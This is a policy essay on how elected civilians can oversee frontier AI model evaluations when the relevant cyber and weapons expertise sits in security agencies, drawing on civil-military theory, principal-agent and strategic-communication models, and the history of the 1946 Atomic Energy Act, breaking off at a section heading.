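# Civilian control of AI oversight when the expertise sits in security agencies

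## What civilian control means and where the AI expertise sits

Civilian control is the principle that elected leaders, and the civilians they appoint, have the final say over a country's armed forces and intelligence agencies, even when experts think their choices are wrong. Most writing on the subject concerns generals and wars. Civilian control is now also an issue for artificial intelligence, because several governments test the most capable AI models, or frontier models, before their developers release them, and rely on intelligence or defence agencies for parts of that work.

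Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may release a new AI model that could help people break into computer networks. An intelligence agency wrote the test for this risk, ran it and classified the results. Nobody in the minister's department has both the skill and the clearance to read them. The agency advises her to block the release. The decision is legally hers, but she has no way to tell whether the advice is good, so in practice she will either follow it or guess.

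The United States came close to this in 2026. In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". One of the bodies responsible is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts communications and enters foreign computer systems. The order differs from the minister's case because companies take part voluntarily and it stops short of licensing, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

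### Three meanings of civilian control

The historian Richard Kohn (1997), in *How Democracies Control the Military*, defined civilian control strictly, as requiring that elected officeholders or their appointees, from outside the professional armed forces, make or approve every government decision, including those on national security. E-International Relations' *Fighting the Experts* quotes this as a doctrine the United States had long accepted, and adds that in practice control depends on political culture. Kohn's definition covers who decides but doesn't specify who does the technical work or who gets to see it.

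Almost everyone supports civilian control, but The Strategy Bridge's *We Want It, What Is It?* argues that this agreement hides differences over what the term means. In AI testing, it can mean that elected leaders make the final decision; that a civilian agency, such as a commerce or science ministry, runs the tests; or that the testers are independent of politics and report what they found even if the president or prime minister dislikes it. People conflate these meanings, but a government can have any one of them without the others.

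An intelligence agency that obeys the president in everything is fully under his control, even if the public and the legislature see nothing. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes democratic control as a chain, in which the public delegates authority to the government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. The link between the president and the agency can hold while the link between the public and the president fails, because voters can't judge a decision they never hear about. In August 2026, a top official said the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Nothing in this suggests that the NSA disobeyed the president, whose order it was carrying out.

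Putting a civilian agency in charge does not fix this by itself. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is a civilian body, and in June 2026 press reports said that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Budd raised those reports in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The executive controlled the agency, and a senator was relying on the press to learn what had happened to its test results.

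Elected leaders can also gain control in ways that make testers less independent. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that someone would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and perhaps money, and both groups could be right. The move strengthens civilian control under Kohn's definition, but it does nothing to protect a tester with bad news. If a testing body's verdict instead bound the minister, the testers would be very independent, but she would lose the authority to make a choice they think is wrong.

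*Civilian Control of the Military* points out that the US Constitution makes both the president and Congress responsible for the military, and argues that an assertive Congress is likely to weaken civilian control by diluting the president's authority. This makes sense for orders to troops, since a general who answers to both can play one off against the other. It is less convincing for secret AI tests, where the legislature may be the only elected body outside the executive that could find out that a test was badly built or that the president had ignored it.

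It is also not obvious who counts as a civilian. *Mightier Than the Sword* recounts that when Donald Trump chose James Mattis, a recently retired general, as defence secretary in 2016, the political scientist Peter Feaver wrote that Mattis would "never become fully civilian" because his values, assumptions and relationships were too shaped by the Marine Corps. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, is staffed largely by civilians, so it would count as civilian under a definition that excludes only the professional armed forces. But its secrecy creates the same difficulty for a minister as a military agency's would. It makes more sense to group military and intelligence bodies together as security agencies, whoever staffs them.

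Feaver's point also applies to people who change jobs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science ministry, says its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. He brings knowledge that a science ministry would otherwise lack, and perhaps also GCHQ's sense of what should stay secret.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Technical staff do most of the work, but at every step somebody makes a judgement that isn't visible in the final score. A minister who doesn't understand the test may miss these judgements.

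Oversight begins with someone choosing which risks to address. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that this planning stage determines which impacts get attention, which people have a say, and what standard of acceptable risk applies. Executive Order 14409 defines the models it covers by their cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at explaining nerve agents would fall outside its definition. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it is a policy choice, made in this case by the president.

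The test itself also needs checking, because the agency could write 100 hacking tasks that don't resemble what a real attacker would face. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments, says evaluators should justify their choice of tasks. It also warns that automatic grading tempts them to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

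Evaluators also make a less visible judgement about how hard to push the model. In a process they call elicitation, they rework the prompts and rerun the test until they think they have seen the model's best performance. Suppose the model solves 35 of the 100 tasks with a plain prompt and 60 after two weeks of such work. Both scores are accurate, but a minister who sees only one can't tell how much effort went into it. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the score, which is what an outside checker would need. It also notes that keeping questions private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them, so some secrecy would remain even if no intelligence agency were involved.

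The threshold is the score above which the government treats the model as dangerous. If it is 50 in this example, the elicitation effort determines whether the model counts as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says experts should agree on the threshold when they design the test, so that nobody argues about it once the results are in. Measurement alone can't settle where the threshold should be, because that also depends on how much damage a country will risk for the sake of a model's benefits. The agency's engineers are no better placed to judge that than the minister. Approving the threshold is probably her best chance of real control, because she can do it in advance, in plain words (an amateur could shut down a hospital's network with the model's help, for example), without reading any classified results.

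Someone then has to interpret the score. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, finds in AI 800-3, its publication on benchmark statistics, that common methods of analysis can rest on unstated assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty. These problems can make the results unusable for decisions. Even if the statistics are perfect, a score of 60 out of 100 doesn't show whether the model could bring down a power company. People who have broken into well-defended networks can make an informed judgement about that, so this is the step where the minister depends most on the agency. Published guidance gives her limited help. The International Network's guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, while NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft with a section on analysing and reporting them.

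The decision on release comes last, and the evidence will rarely settle it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The agency can tell the minister what the model did in the test and what an attacker might do with it. If it also tells her to block the release, she should know that this advice includes the agency's view of how much risk is worth taking.

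### Who knows what

All this matters less if the minister can find other people to read the results. People usually assume she can't, because security agencies have most of the talent. The membership of a US taskforce gives a rough idea of which agencies have expertise and how much it differs between them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024, with CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) as chair. The first members included the NSA and the Defense Department's AI office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health.

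Most people skilled in machine learning, meaning those who can train AI models, prompt them well and examine how they work internally, are in companies. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to its education chapter, 62.75% of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 31.59% went to academia. Government's share stayed below 5% in every year from 2010 to 2024. That share includes civilian ministries as well as security agencies, so few new specialists join security agencies, though the figures leave out contractors and staff whom the agencies train themselves.

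Some government machine-learning specialists work in civilian AI institutes. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI is much smaller, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a widespread view that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. The premise that the expertise sits in security agencies therefore doesn't hold for machine learning. Transformer's complaint is that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

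The premise that the expertise sits in security agencies is strongest for offensive cyber skill. Breaking into foreign networks is part of the job at the NSA and GCHQ. Outsiders can practise on systems whose owners consent, but breaking into any others would usually be a crime. The agencies' lead isn't total. AISI studies how far models can assist cyberattacks, and Transformer reports that AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss. But those seem to be weaknesses in the AI models, and finding them takes a different skill from running an intrusion against a defended target.

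Defence and energy laboratories hold classified knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the United States the national laboratories belong to the Energy Department, which is outside defence and intelligence, so secrecy is a greater obstacle for a civilian overseer than ownership. Some chemistry knowledge is also public. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A published test presumably leaves out classified knowledge.

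A good cyber evaluation needs at least two of these skills. A machine-learning engineer who has never broken into a network might raise the model's score to 60 without knowing what that score means. An experienced hacker who doesn't understand AI models well might stop at 35 and report no cause for concern. So the agency in the minister's story probably needs outside help too, which gives her some leverage.

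### Staff, pay and clearances

Britain has made a serious attempt to hire the AI experts its civilian ministries lack. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Expression of Interest*, an open call for technical staff, offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. A technical allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total, and base pay in the lowest band is only £39,850. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in offensive-security research in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Candidates had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a far more intrusive check than most AISI jobs require. Two advertisements are thin evidence, and the Turing is not GCHQ, but they count against the idea that secret work always pays better.

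Elsewhere there are few specialists. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, employs 30 people to study little more than the risks from AI agents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Office is unlikely to find enough specialists to cover the whole range of AI risks. In the United States, Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, has launched a fellowship to address an "urgent shortage" of staff who understand AI security, according to its *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon has an interest in reporting a shortage, but the Congressional Research Service also found that Executive Order 14409 left unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the classified benchmark and which organisation should do what.

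Clearance and citizenship rules narrow the pool of candidates further. AISI normally requires only a baseline check and may hire applicants of any nationality, whereas CAISI requires US citizenship, according to NIST. AISI's policy gives it more candidates, but staff with only a baseline check cannot access top-secret files.

American figures on clearance times differ because they count different things. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows background investigations for the highest-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, falling from 157 days to 60. This figure covers only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. A newer official measure averages all cases and includes adjudication, the decision on whether to grant the clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that a Top Secret case takes 243 days by that measure, including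 126 for adjudication. The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. These figures warrant some caution, because GAO, Congress's audit office, cites a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not record their processing times accurately.

The council estimates that about 80% of people can start work before their vetting is complete, but that does not mean they can read top-secret test results. The executive order gives the government 30 days to examine a new model before it goes to other trusted partners. If a civilian department realised on the first day that it needed its own cleared expert, it would, at the average pace, get one about seven months after the 30 days had ended, unless it borrowed someone from the agency it wanted to check.

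## Why experts are hard to oversee: theories of civilian control

Since the 1950s, political scientists have studied the kind of problem a minister faces when she borrows an expert from the agency she wants to check, mostly with generals in mind. They disagree about how far she should let the experts govern themselves. Economists have asked a similar question about how much an adviser will reveal when he knows more than the person he advises and wants something slightly different. Almost none of this work is about testing AI models, so any implications for them are inferences, except where a source makes the connection.

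### Leaving the experts alone or questioning them

Much of the later literature is an argument with Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington distinguished two ways of controlling an army. Under subjective control, a civilian group, such as a party or a parliament, controls the army by making it share the group's politics. Under objective control, civilians give officers autonomy in military matters, and officers stay out of politics in return. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, he left operational and tactical decisions to officers, and policy and grand strategy to civilians. Huntington thought this bargain would make an army more obedient and better at fighting. But in *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, he argued that the Constitution's eighteenth-century provisions for civilian control had come to obstruct it.

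A follower of Huntington would probably have the minister approve the danger threshold and decide on release. The agency would choose the tasks, do the elicitation and grade the results, but would not say publicly what she should decide. This is attractive because it doesn't require her to do things she can't do. According to War on the Rocks, the same idea appeared in American cyber policy when Donald Trump rescinded an Obama-era directive on offensive cyber operations. The change was based on the assumption that a professional force could protect society without constant civilian oversight.

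The Ashbrook Center (2007) lists three objections to Huntington. His theory doesn't fit the evidence from the Cold War, the American military of the late nineteenth century was less isolated than he claimed, and the line between military and political matters is less clear than some of his readers suppose. The third objection matters most for AI testing. How hard to push a model during elicitation is a technical choice, but in the earlier example it determined whether the model crossed the threshold. A minister who leaves elicitation entirely to the agency therefore also gives it part of the release decision.

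According to the Ashbrook Center, many officers also concluded from Huntington's book that they had a right to insist that civilians heed their advice, although his bargain left policy to civilians. Fissell (2026) accepts that expertise can help legitimate military influence on policy, but settles on a norm against political advocacy by the military. In AI testing, such a norm would allow experts to brief civilians frankly on what a model did, but not to campaign to have it blocked. Civilians can also reject Huntington's bargain. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak 2020) describes how the Canadian armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963 and political leaders have largely ignored them.

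The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the separate military sphere was disappearing, because officers increasingly did managerial and technical work like that of civilians, and even small military actions had political effects. He therefore thought civilian control should rest on officers sharing the values of the society around them. A government that took this view might rotate AI testers between the security agency, the civilian institute and universities, so that nobody spends a whole career inside one institution. Adam Beaumont's move from GCHQ to AISI is an example of such mixing. But a minister can't inspect people's values, and mixing could also spread the agency's habits to the civilian institute. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, found neither Huntington's model nor Janowitz's attractive after the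 Cold War.

Eliot Cohen, in *Supreme Command* (2002), rejected the idea that civilians should keep out of the details. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely and sometimes overruled them. He called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian decides. A minister following Cohen would ask the agency why it chose these 100 tasks, who tried to raise the score and for how long, and whether another team would get the same result. If she learned that one person had tried for an afternoon, she would understand that this was little effort, even without knowing how a neural network works.

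Cohen's advice is the easiest to act on, since it requires no reorganisation. But he chose four war leaders whom most people remember as successes, so his book can't show how often this kind of questioning does harm. Battles also eventually showed whether the leaders' generals had been right, while a classified evaluation may never be tested in a comparable way.

### Agency theory: when it pays to disobey

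In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver explains civilian control through incentives. He treats the civilian executive as a principal, who delegates a task, and the military as the agent who carries it out. He argues that the military's obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

The principal begins by setting the task and deciding how closely to monitor the agent. Monitoring can be intrusive, with inspectors and audits, or it can leave the agent mostly alone. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that monitoring is likely to be less intrusive the more it costs. The agent then chooses to work or to shirk. Feaver uses "shirking" to mean pursuing one's own preferences instead of the principal's, so an agency can shirk while working hard. An agency that wanted a model blocked might spend months pushing up the model's score and little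 time checking whether the tasks were realistic. If the principal finds out, she decides whether to punish the agency, for example by cutting its budget, removing its director or giving the work to somebody else.

In simplified form, the agency complies when:

chance of detection × chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from shirking

Suppose the minister has a 20% chance of detecting a skewed test, would punish half the cases she detected, and could impose a penalty of 30 units, measured in whatever the agency values. The expected penalty for shirking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3. If the agency gains 5 from getting its way, it will shirk. Doubling the chance of detection to 40% raises the expected penalty to 6, and the agency complies.

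Secrecy lowers the first term, the chance of detection. When a test is public, journalists, academics and rival companies may notice a flaw without any effort by the minister. Classification excludes most of these people, and many of those who remain work for the agency. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the expected penalty for shirking is only 0.75. Even if punishment were certain to follow detection, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to outweigh a gain of 5, and few ministers could threaten one that severe.

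Detection would be difficult even without secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies agency theory to officials who delegate work to AI systems. The standard model it sets out assumes that the principal can't observe the agent's actions directly and must judge its performance from outcomes. With AI tests there may be no outcome to judge. If the minister blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have helped someone bring down a power company. If she releases it and a year passes without an attack, the test may have been right, or attackers may have been slow to use it.

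The standard model also assumes that the principal has the upper hand in bargaining. This is doubtful if one agency employs nearly everyone who can do the work, because punishing the agency would also damage the minister's next test. Political standing also matters. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two clear cases of insubordination, by Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War and by Colin Powell over Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur, while Powell, a national hero after the Gulf War, kept his post.

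Feaver's theory is less useful when the agency is honestly mistaken. If its staff stop testing too early because they believe the model can do no better, they aren't shirking, and threatening to punish them won't correct the score. Someone else has to run the test again. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to agency theory, on the view that officers act on principles absorbed from their service as well as on what they stand to gain or lose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* objects that these may be the wrong principles. For instance, an intelligence agency's staff might keep test results from the minister's other advisers and sincerely think they were doing their duty.

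### What a biased adviser will reveal

An agency can also steer a decision without disobeying anyone, by choosing what to tell the minister. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a better-informed adviser will reveal to someone with different aims.

The standard textbook version fits the minister's problem quite well. A model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agency sees it. The agency sends the minister a message she can't verify, and she then chooses how tightly to restrict the model, on the same scale. She wants the restriction to equal the danger. The agency wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the bias, perhaps because people will blame the agency for an attack but won't thank it for a useful product. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restriction and the one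 it wanted, and sending the message adds nothing to it.

Exact reports can't work under these conditions. If the minister believed the agency's numbers, the agency would add b to each of them. Knowing this, she would subtract b, so it would add more. Broad categories, such as low, medium and high, can work, because the agency can then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which would produce a tighter restriction than even it wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only which category the truth falls into. There can be at most N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b < 1.

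With b = 0.05, three categories are possible (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) and four are not (1.2). Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. "Low" covers dangers from 0 to about 0.13, "medium" covers about 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" covers the rest, which is more than half the scale. So an agency that leans towards caution is most precise about the models it considers safe and vaguest about those it considers dangerous, where the minister most needs detail.

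If she keeps the decision, her average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is what she would lose with N equal categories, and the second is the extra loss because bias makes the categories unequal. If she hands the decision to the agency, it always sets a restriction that is too tight by b, and her loss is b². Dessein (2002) compared these two options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*.

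| Bias (b) | Categories (N) | Loss if she keeps the decision | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.16 |

At b = 0.05, keeping the decision makes her loss about six times as large as delegating would. At b = 0.3, the agency's advice can't distinguish even two categories, so she learns nothing from it and sets the restriction at 0.5, yet she does slightly better than if she delegated. She therefore does better to delegate when the bias is below about 0.29 and to keep the decision when it is above that. In this version of the problem, delegation is better whenever the advice can be informative, because with two or more categories the second part of her loss is at least b², which is her whole loss from delegating.

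Dessein found that a principal should delegate as long as the conflict of aims isn't too large relative to her own uncertainty. A minister who knows very little about AI therefore has more reason to let the agency decide. He also found that a principal sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary. A civilian testing institute might fill that role if its aims lay between the minister's and the agency's. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, Dessein found, unless the conflict is extreme. One reason is that an agency expecting a veto will shape its proposals to get past it.

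These results are uncomfortable for anyone who believes in civilian control, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI tests. First, the minister may only be able to release or block a model. *Accept or Reject* examines yes-or-no decisions by a principal with no information of her own, and finds that informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. Suppose the minister would block any model with a danger above 0.6, while the agency would block any above 0.4. When the agency advises her to block, the average danger is 0.7, so she follows the advice, even though she would have released some of those models if she had seen their scores. The agency therefore gets every decision it wants, although she keeps the legal power. If the agency would instead block any model above 0.1, the average danger when it advised blocking would be only 0.55, and she would do better to ignore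 its warnings.

The assumption that she can't verify the message may matter more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford and Sobel approach with older models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie about it. If the agency could show her a trustworthy record of the test, and she knew that it could, she would have good reason to take any gap as a sign that the agency was hiding something. In the simplest models of this kind, the adviser ends up disclosing everything. Records that someone outside the agency can check could therefore help her more than closer agreement about aims.

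She also has to know b, the agency's bias. An agency that strongly wants to keep a newly found software flaw secret for its own use might have a much larger bias than its director admits, perhaps in the opposite direction. The model also assumes that the agency knows the danger exactly, but the agency may lack the machine-learning skill to measure it. The uniform scale and squared losses are there for convenience, and *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé 2022) extends the analysis of small biases beyond them. With squared losses, restricting an AI model too little is no worse than restricting it too much by the same amount, which few people would accept if the danger were a nerve agent.

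Finally, the model measures only the quality of decisions, but democracies also care who makes them. Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, quote Feaver's phrase that "civilians have the right to be wrong" and justify it by saying that civilians are much more directly accountable to the people. A minister who delegated every release decision to a slightly biased agency might get better decisions on average and still have given up civilian control.

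### Deference by choice

*Principals with Agency* (2022) tested whether civilian leaders use better information when they have it, as most proposals for giving ministers more control assume. It examined three areas of American policy between the Reagan and Obama administrations. The military had a near-monopoly on expertise in only one of them, but civilian leaders ended up adopting its preferences in all three, including the two where civilians had credible alternatives.

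Special operations forces, the small units that carry out raids and hostage rescues, had a near-monopoly on information about themselves because nobody could study them without their permission. In the 1980s Congress created a separate command for them over the defence secretary's objections, along with a civilian office in the Pentagon that was supposed to provide expertise and oversight. The office came to depend on the command for information, and the command relied on the office to argue its case to the secretary. A civilian AI office that got all its evidence from one security agency could easily end up depending on that agency and arguing its case too.

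Presidents could get advice on cyber policy from many people outside the military. George W. Bush gave the lead to the Homeland Security Department, whose 2003 strategy was mostly about reducing vulnerabilities. In 2006 the Joint Staff, the military's central planning body, described cyberspace as a domain of war and emphasised the benefits of attack. Barack Obama entered office with much the same defensive outlook as Bush, and the Justice Department, the State Department and the CIA reportedly resisted military action. Yet investigators attribute the Stuxnet program, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2009, to the United States, and by the end of Obama's second term his defence secretary had publicly acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Islamic State. Obama also wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons, and some of the many civilian experts he heard from agreed with him, but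 after eight years he had made few lasting changes.

*Principals with Agency* concludes that civilians choose to defer to the military, because opposing military advice is politically risky and agreeing with it is often useful. Giving civilians rival experts therefore won't necessarily strengthen their control, and a well-staffed civilian testing centre may not solve the problem. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, though. All the cases ended in deference, so they can't show what was different when civilians overruled the military. In the cyber case, the military also gained more control over information as Cyber Command expanded, and classification gave the command leverage, so something like a monopoly was returning. Presidents may also have changed their minds as foreign attacks increased.

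Other work suggests that leaders' decisions depend partly on which advisers they consult. Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues (2024) compiled 2,685 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the presidents' own dispositions. Schub, in *Informing the Leader*, argues that advisers specialise according to the bureaucracy they run. Some concentrate on an adversary's military strength, which is relatively easy to assess, and others on its political attributes, which are harder to assess. In a meeting about an AI model, the security agency would bring a score, but the benefits the country would lose by blocking the model are harder to measure, and perhaps nobody present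 would have the job of estimating them.

### Public opinion and the price of overruling experts

If deference is political, its consequences for politicians depend partly on voters. Krebs and Ralston surveyed 913 Americans in June 2021, repeating questions that the Triangle Institute for Security Studies had asked in 1998 and 1999. The share who agreed that high-ranking civilians, rather than officers, should have the final say on using force had fallen from 53% to 43%. Strong agreement fell from around 30% to 15% among Republicans and from around 30% to 24% among Democrats. The overall drop is too large to be sampling error, but some of it may come from recruiting respondents differently, since the 2021 survey used an online platform.

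The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Dangerous Deference* (2026) reports that many British respondents also appear to think civilian policymakers should defer to the military, even on whether to use force.

Experiments come closer to showing that the military's opinion itself changes minds. In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They told some participants what senior military leaders thought about a question before asking it, then compared their answers with those of participants who had not been told. They found that senior officers could "nudge" opinion under certain conditions, a modest effect by their own description. They also point out that by leaking their views, officers might reduce support for an operation they opposed or pressure leaders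 into one they favoured.

People defer to military officials partly for reasons other than expertise. *Armies and Influence* (Jost and Kertzer 2024) reports two conjoint experiments, which randomly vary several features of an imaginary person at once to see which of them sway respondents. In one, Americans chose between conflicting information from cabinet advisers. In the other, they considered candidates for cabinet posts. They deferred more to people with military backgrounds, even on issues unrelated to the military. So a general who warned against releasing an AI model might persuade the public better than a machine-learning researcher who knew far more about it.

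All these studies concern soldiers, and most concern war, so it is uncertain how far the same prestige extends to a signals-intelligence agency. Senior military officers have long directed the NSA, which may lend it some of that prestige. GCHQ's staff are mostly civilians who work out of most voters' sight. A minister who overrules an intelligence agency can't fully explain why without revealing classified material, which gives the agency a further advantage that opinion surveys don't measure. If an attack follows, a leak that she ignored a warning could end her career.

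### Applying the theory to cyber and AI

Scholars have applied civil–military theory to cyber operations for some time. *Cyber Operations, Legal Secrecy, and Civil-Military Relations* argues that cyber tools are unusually hard to monitor because they are complex and varied, and because the civilians responsible for deciding whether to use them are often the least likely to know them well. It adds that Congress and the president have delegated authority partly through classified documents with the force of law. In Feaver's terms, this secrecy lowers the chance of detection because outsiders can see neither what the agency did nor what it was permitted to do.

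Lawfare's *Soldiers, Statesmen and Cyber Crises* suggests that cyber conflict also changes what officers want. Generals have tended to resist new wars because they know how many lives wars take, but they may favour a cyber fight over a physical one. If that is right, civilians can't assume that the military will be as cautious about cyber conflict as it has often been about war. For AI testing, it would mean that an agency might exaggerate a model's danger to the public while being keen to use the model itself.

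Recent research on the military and AI is mostly about AI as a tool. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, for example, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study what shapes American service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The theoretical work closest to the problem of oversight is about companies. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments can't maximise both the competence of the private experts they rely on and control over those experts. Experts with the most independent knowledge are the hardest to control, and tight control makes them less useful.

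Johansen and Kruck expect a government's choice of approach to depend on how fast technology is changing and how intense geopolitical rivalry is. When technical change dominates, governments use soft regulation, such as voluntary codes, to avoid slowing companies down. When rivalry dominates, they build their own capacity. When both are strong, they turn to hard regulation, with binding rules, monitoring and sanctions, and when both are mild, they collaborate. Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons from collaboration to soft regulation, then to central capacity-building and finally to hard regulation.

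A security agency differs from a company because the government sets its budget, can usually replace its head, and need not fear that it will sell its services abroad. But a similar trade-off seems likely. A minister who required civilian approval of every prompt would control the test completely but probably learn little within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. The order combines voluntary participation by companies with a growing testing capacity inside the state. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to become dissatisfied with whichever approach they choose and to keep reforming it. If the same holds for AI testing, the division of work between the NSA and civilian agencies will probably change before long.

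## Atomic energy: a civilian commission takes over a military programme, 1945 to 1974

In 1946 Congress transferred the most secret weapons programme in the United States from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The Army had built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, so nearly everyone who understood the weapon worked for the Army or one of its contractors. Congress made the commission the new employer of these experts rather than finding someone else to check their work. The commission kept responsibility for designing and making the bombs, but within about 20 years it lost custody of the finished bombs to the military, with hardly anyone disobeying an order.

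### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department made the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given a part-time board sweeping powers over atomic research. Serving officers could have sat on the board and held its two top full-time posts, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). President Harry Truman at first asked Congress to pass the bill quickly, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in its favour.

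The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, while many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, those at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over. The Nuclear Museum describes how the Chicago scientists enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the bill would prejudge how best to carry out research. The scientists' objections were at least as much about working conditions as about democracy, but they helped turn Congress and eventually Truman against the bill.

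The campaigners called it a military bill, but the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this was not entirely true (*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, 2012). The Army helped draft the bill, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb), but it too would have set up a new body outside the Army. The dispute was largely about whether officers could run that body.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December 1945. Groves opposed it, partly because it gave civilians custody of the weapons themselves. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian members, to develop, make and keep atomic weapons. The president could direct the AEC to hand weapons to the armed forces.

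The military got a Military Liaison Committee to deal with the AEC on policy, and an officer had to head the AEC's weapons division. Congress got a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, which could hold hearings, act on legislation and hire its own technical staff. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who had proposed the liaison committee, said there should not be "a single closed door" to either committee.

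The Act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons and producing the material for them. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, until the AEC released it, whereas a document normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it is. In 1979 the government used this rule to obtain a temporary injunction against a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had worked from public sources.

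At first the rule put the military at a disadvantage, because it had to ask civilians for the secrets. Wellerstein writes that officers couldn't practise with empty bomb casings because even looking at one required a clearance with a full FBI investigation.

### Where the AEC got its experts

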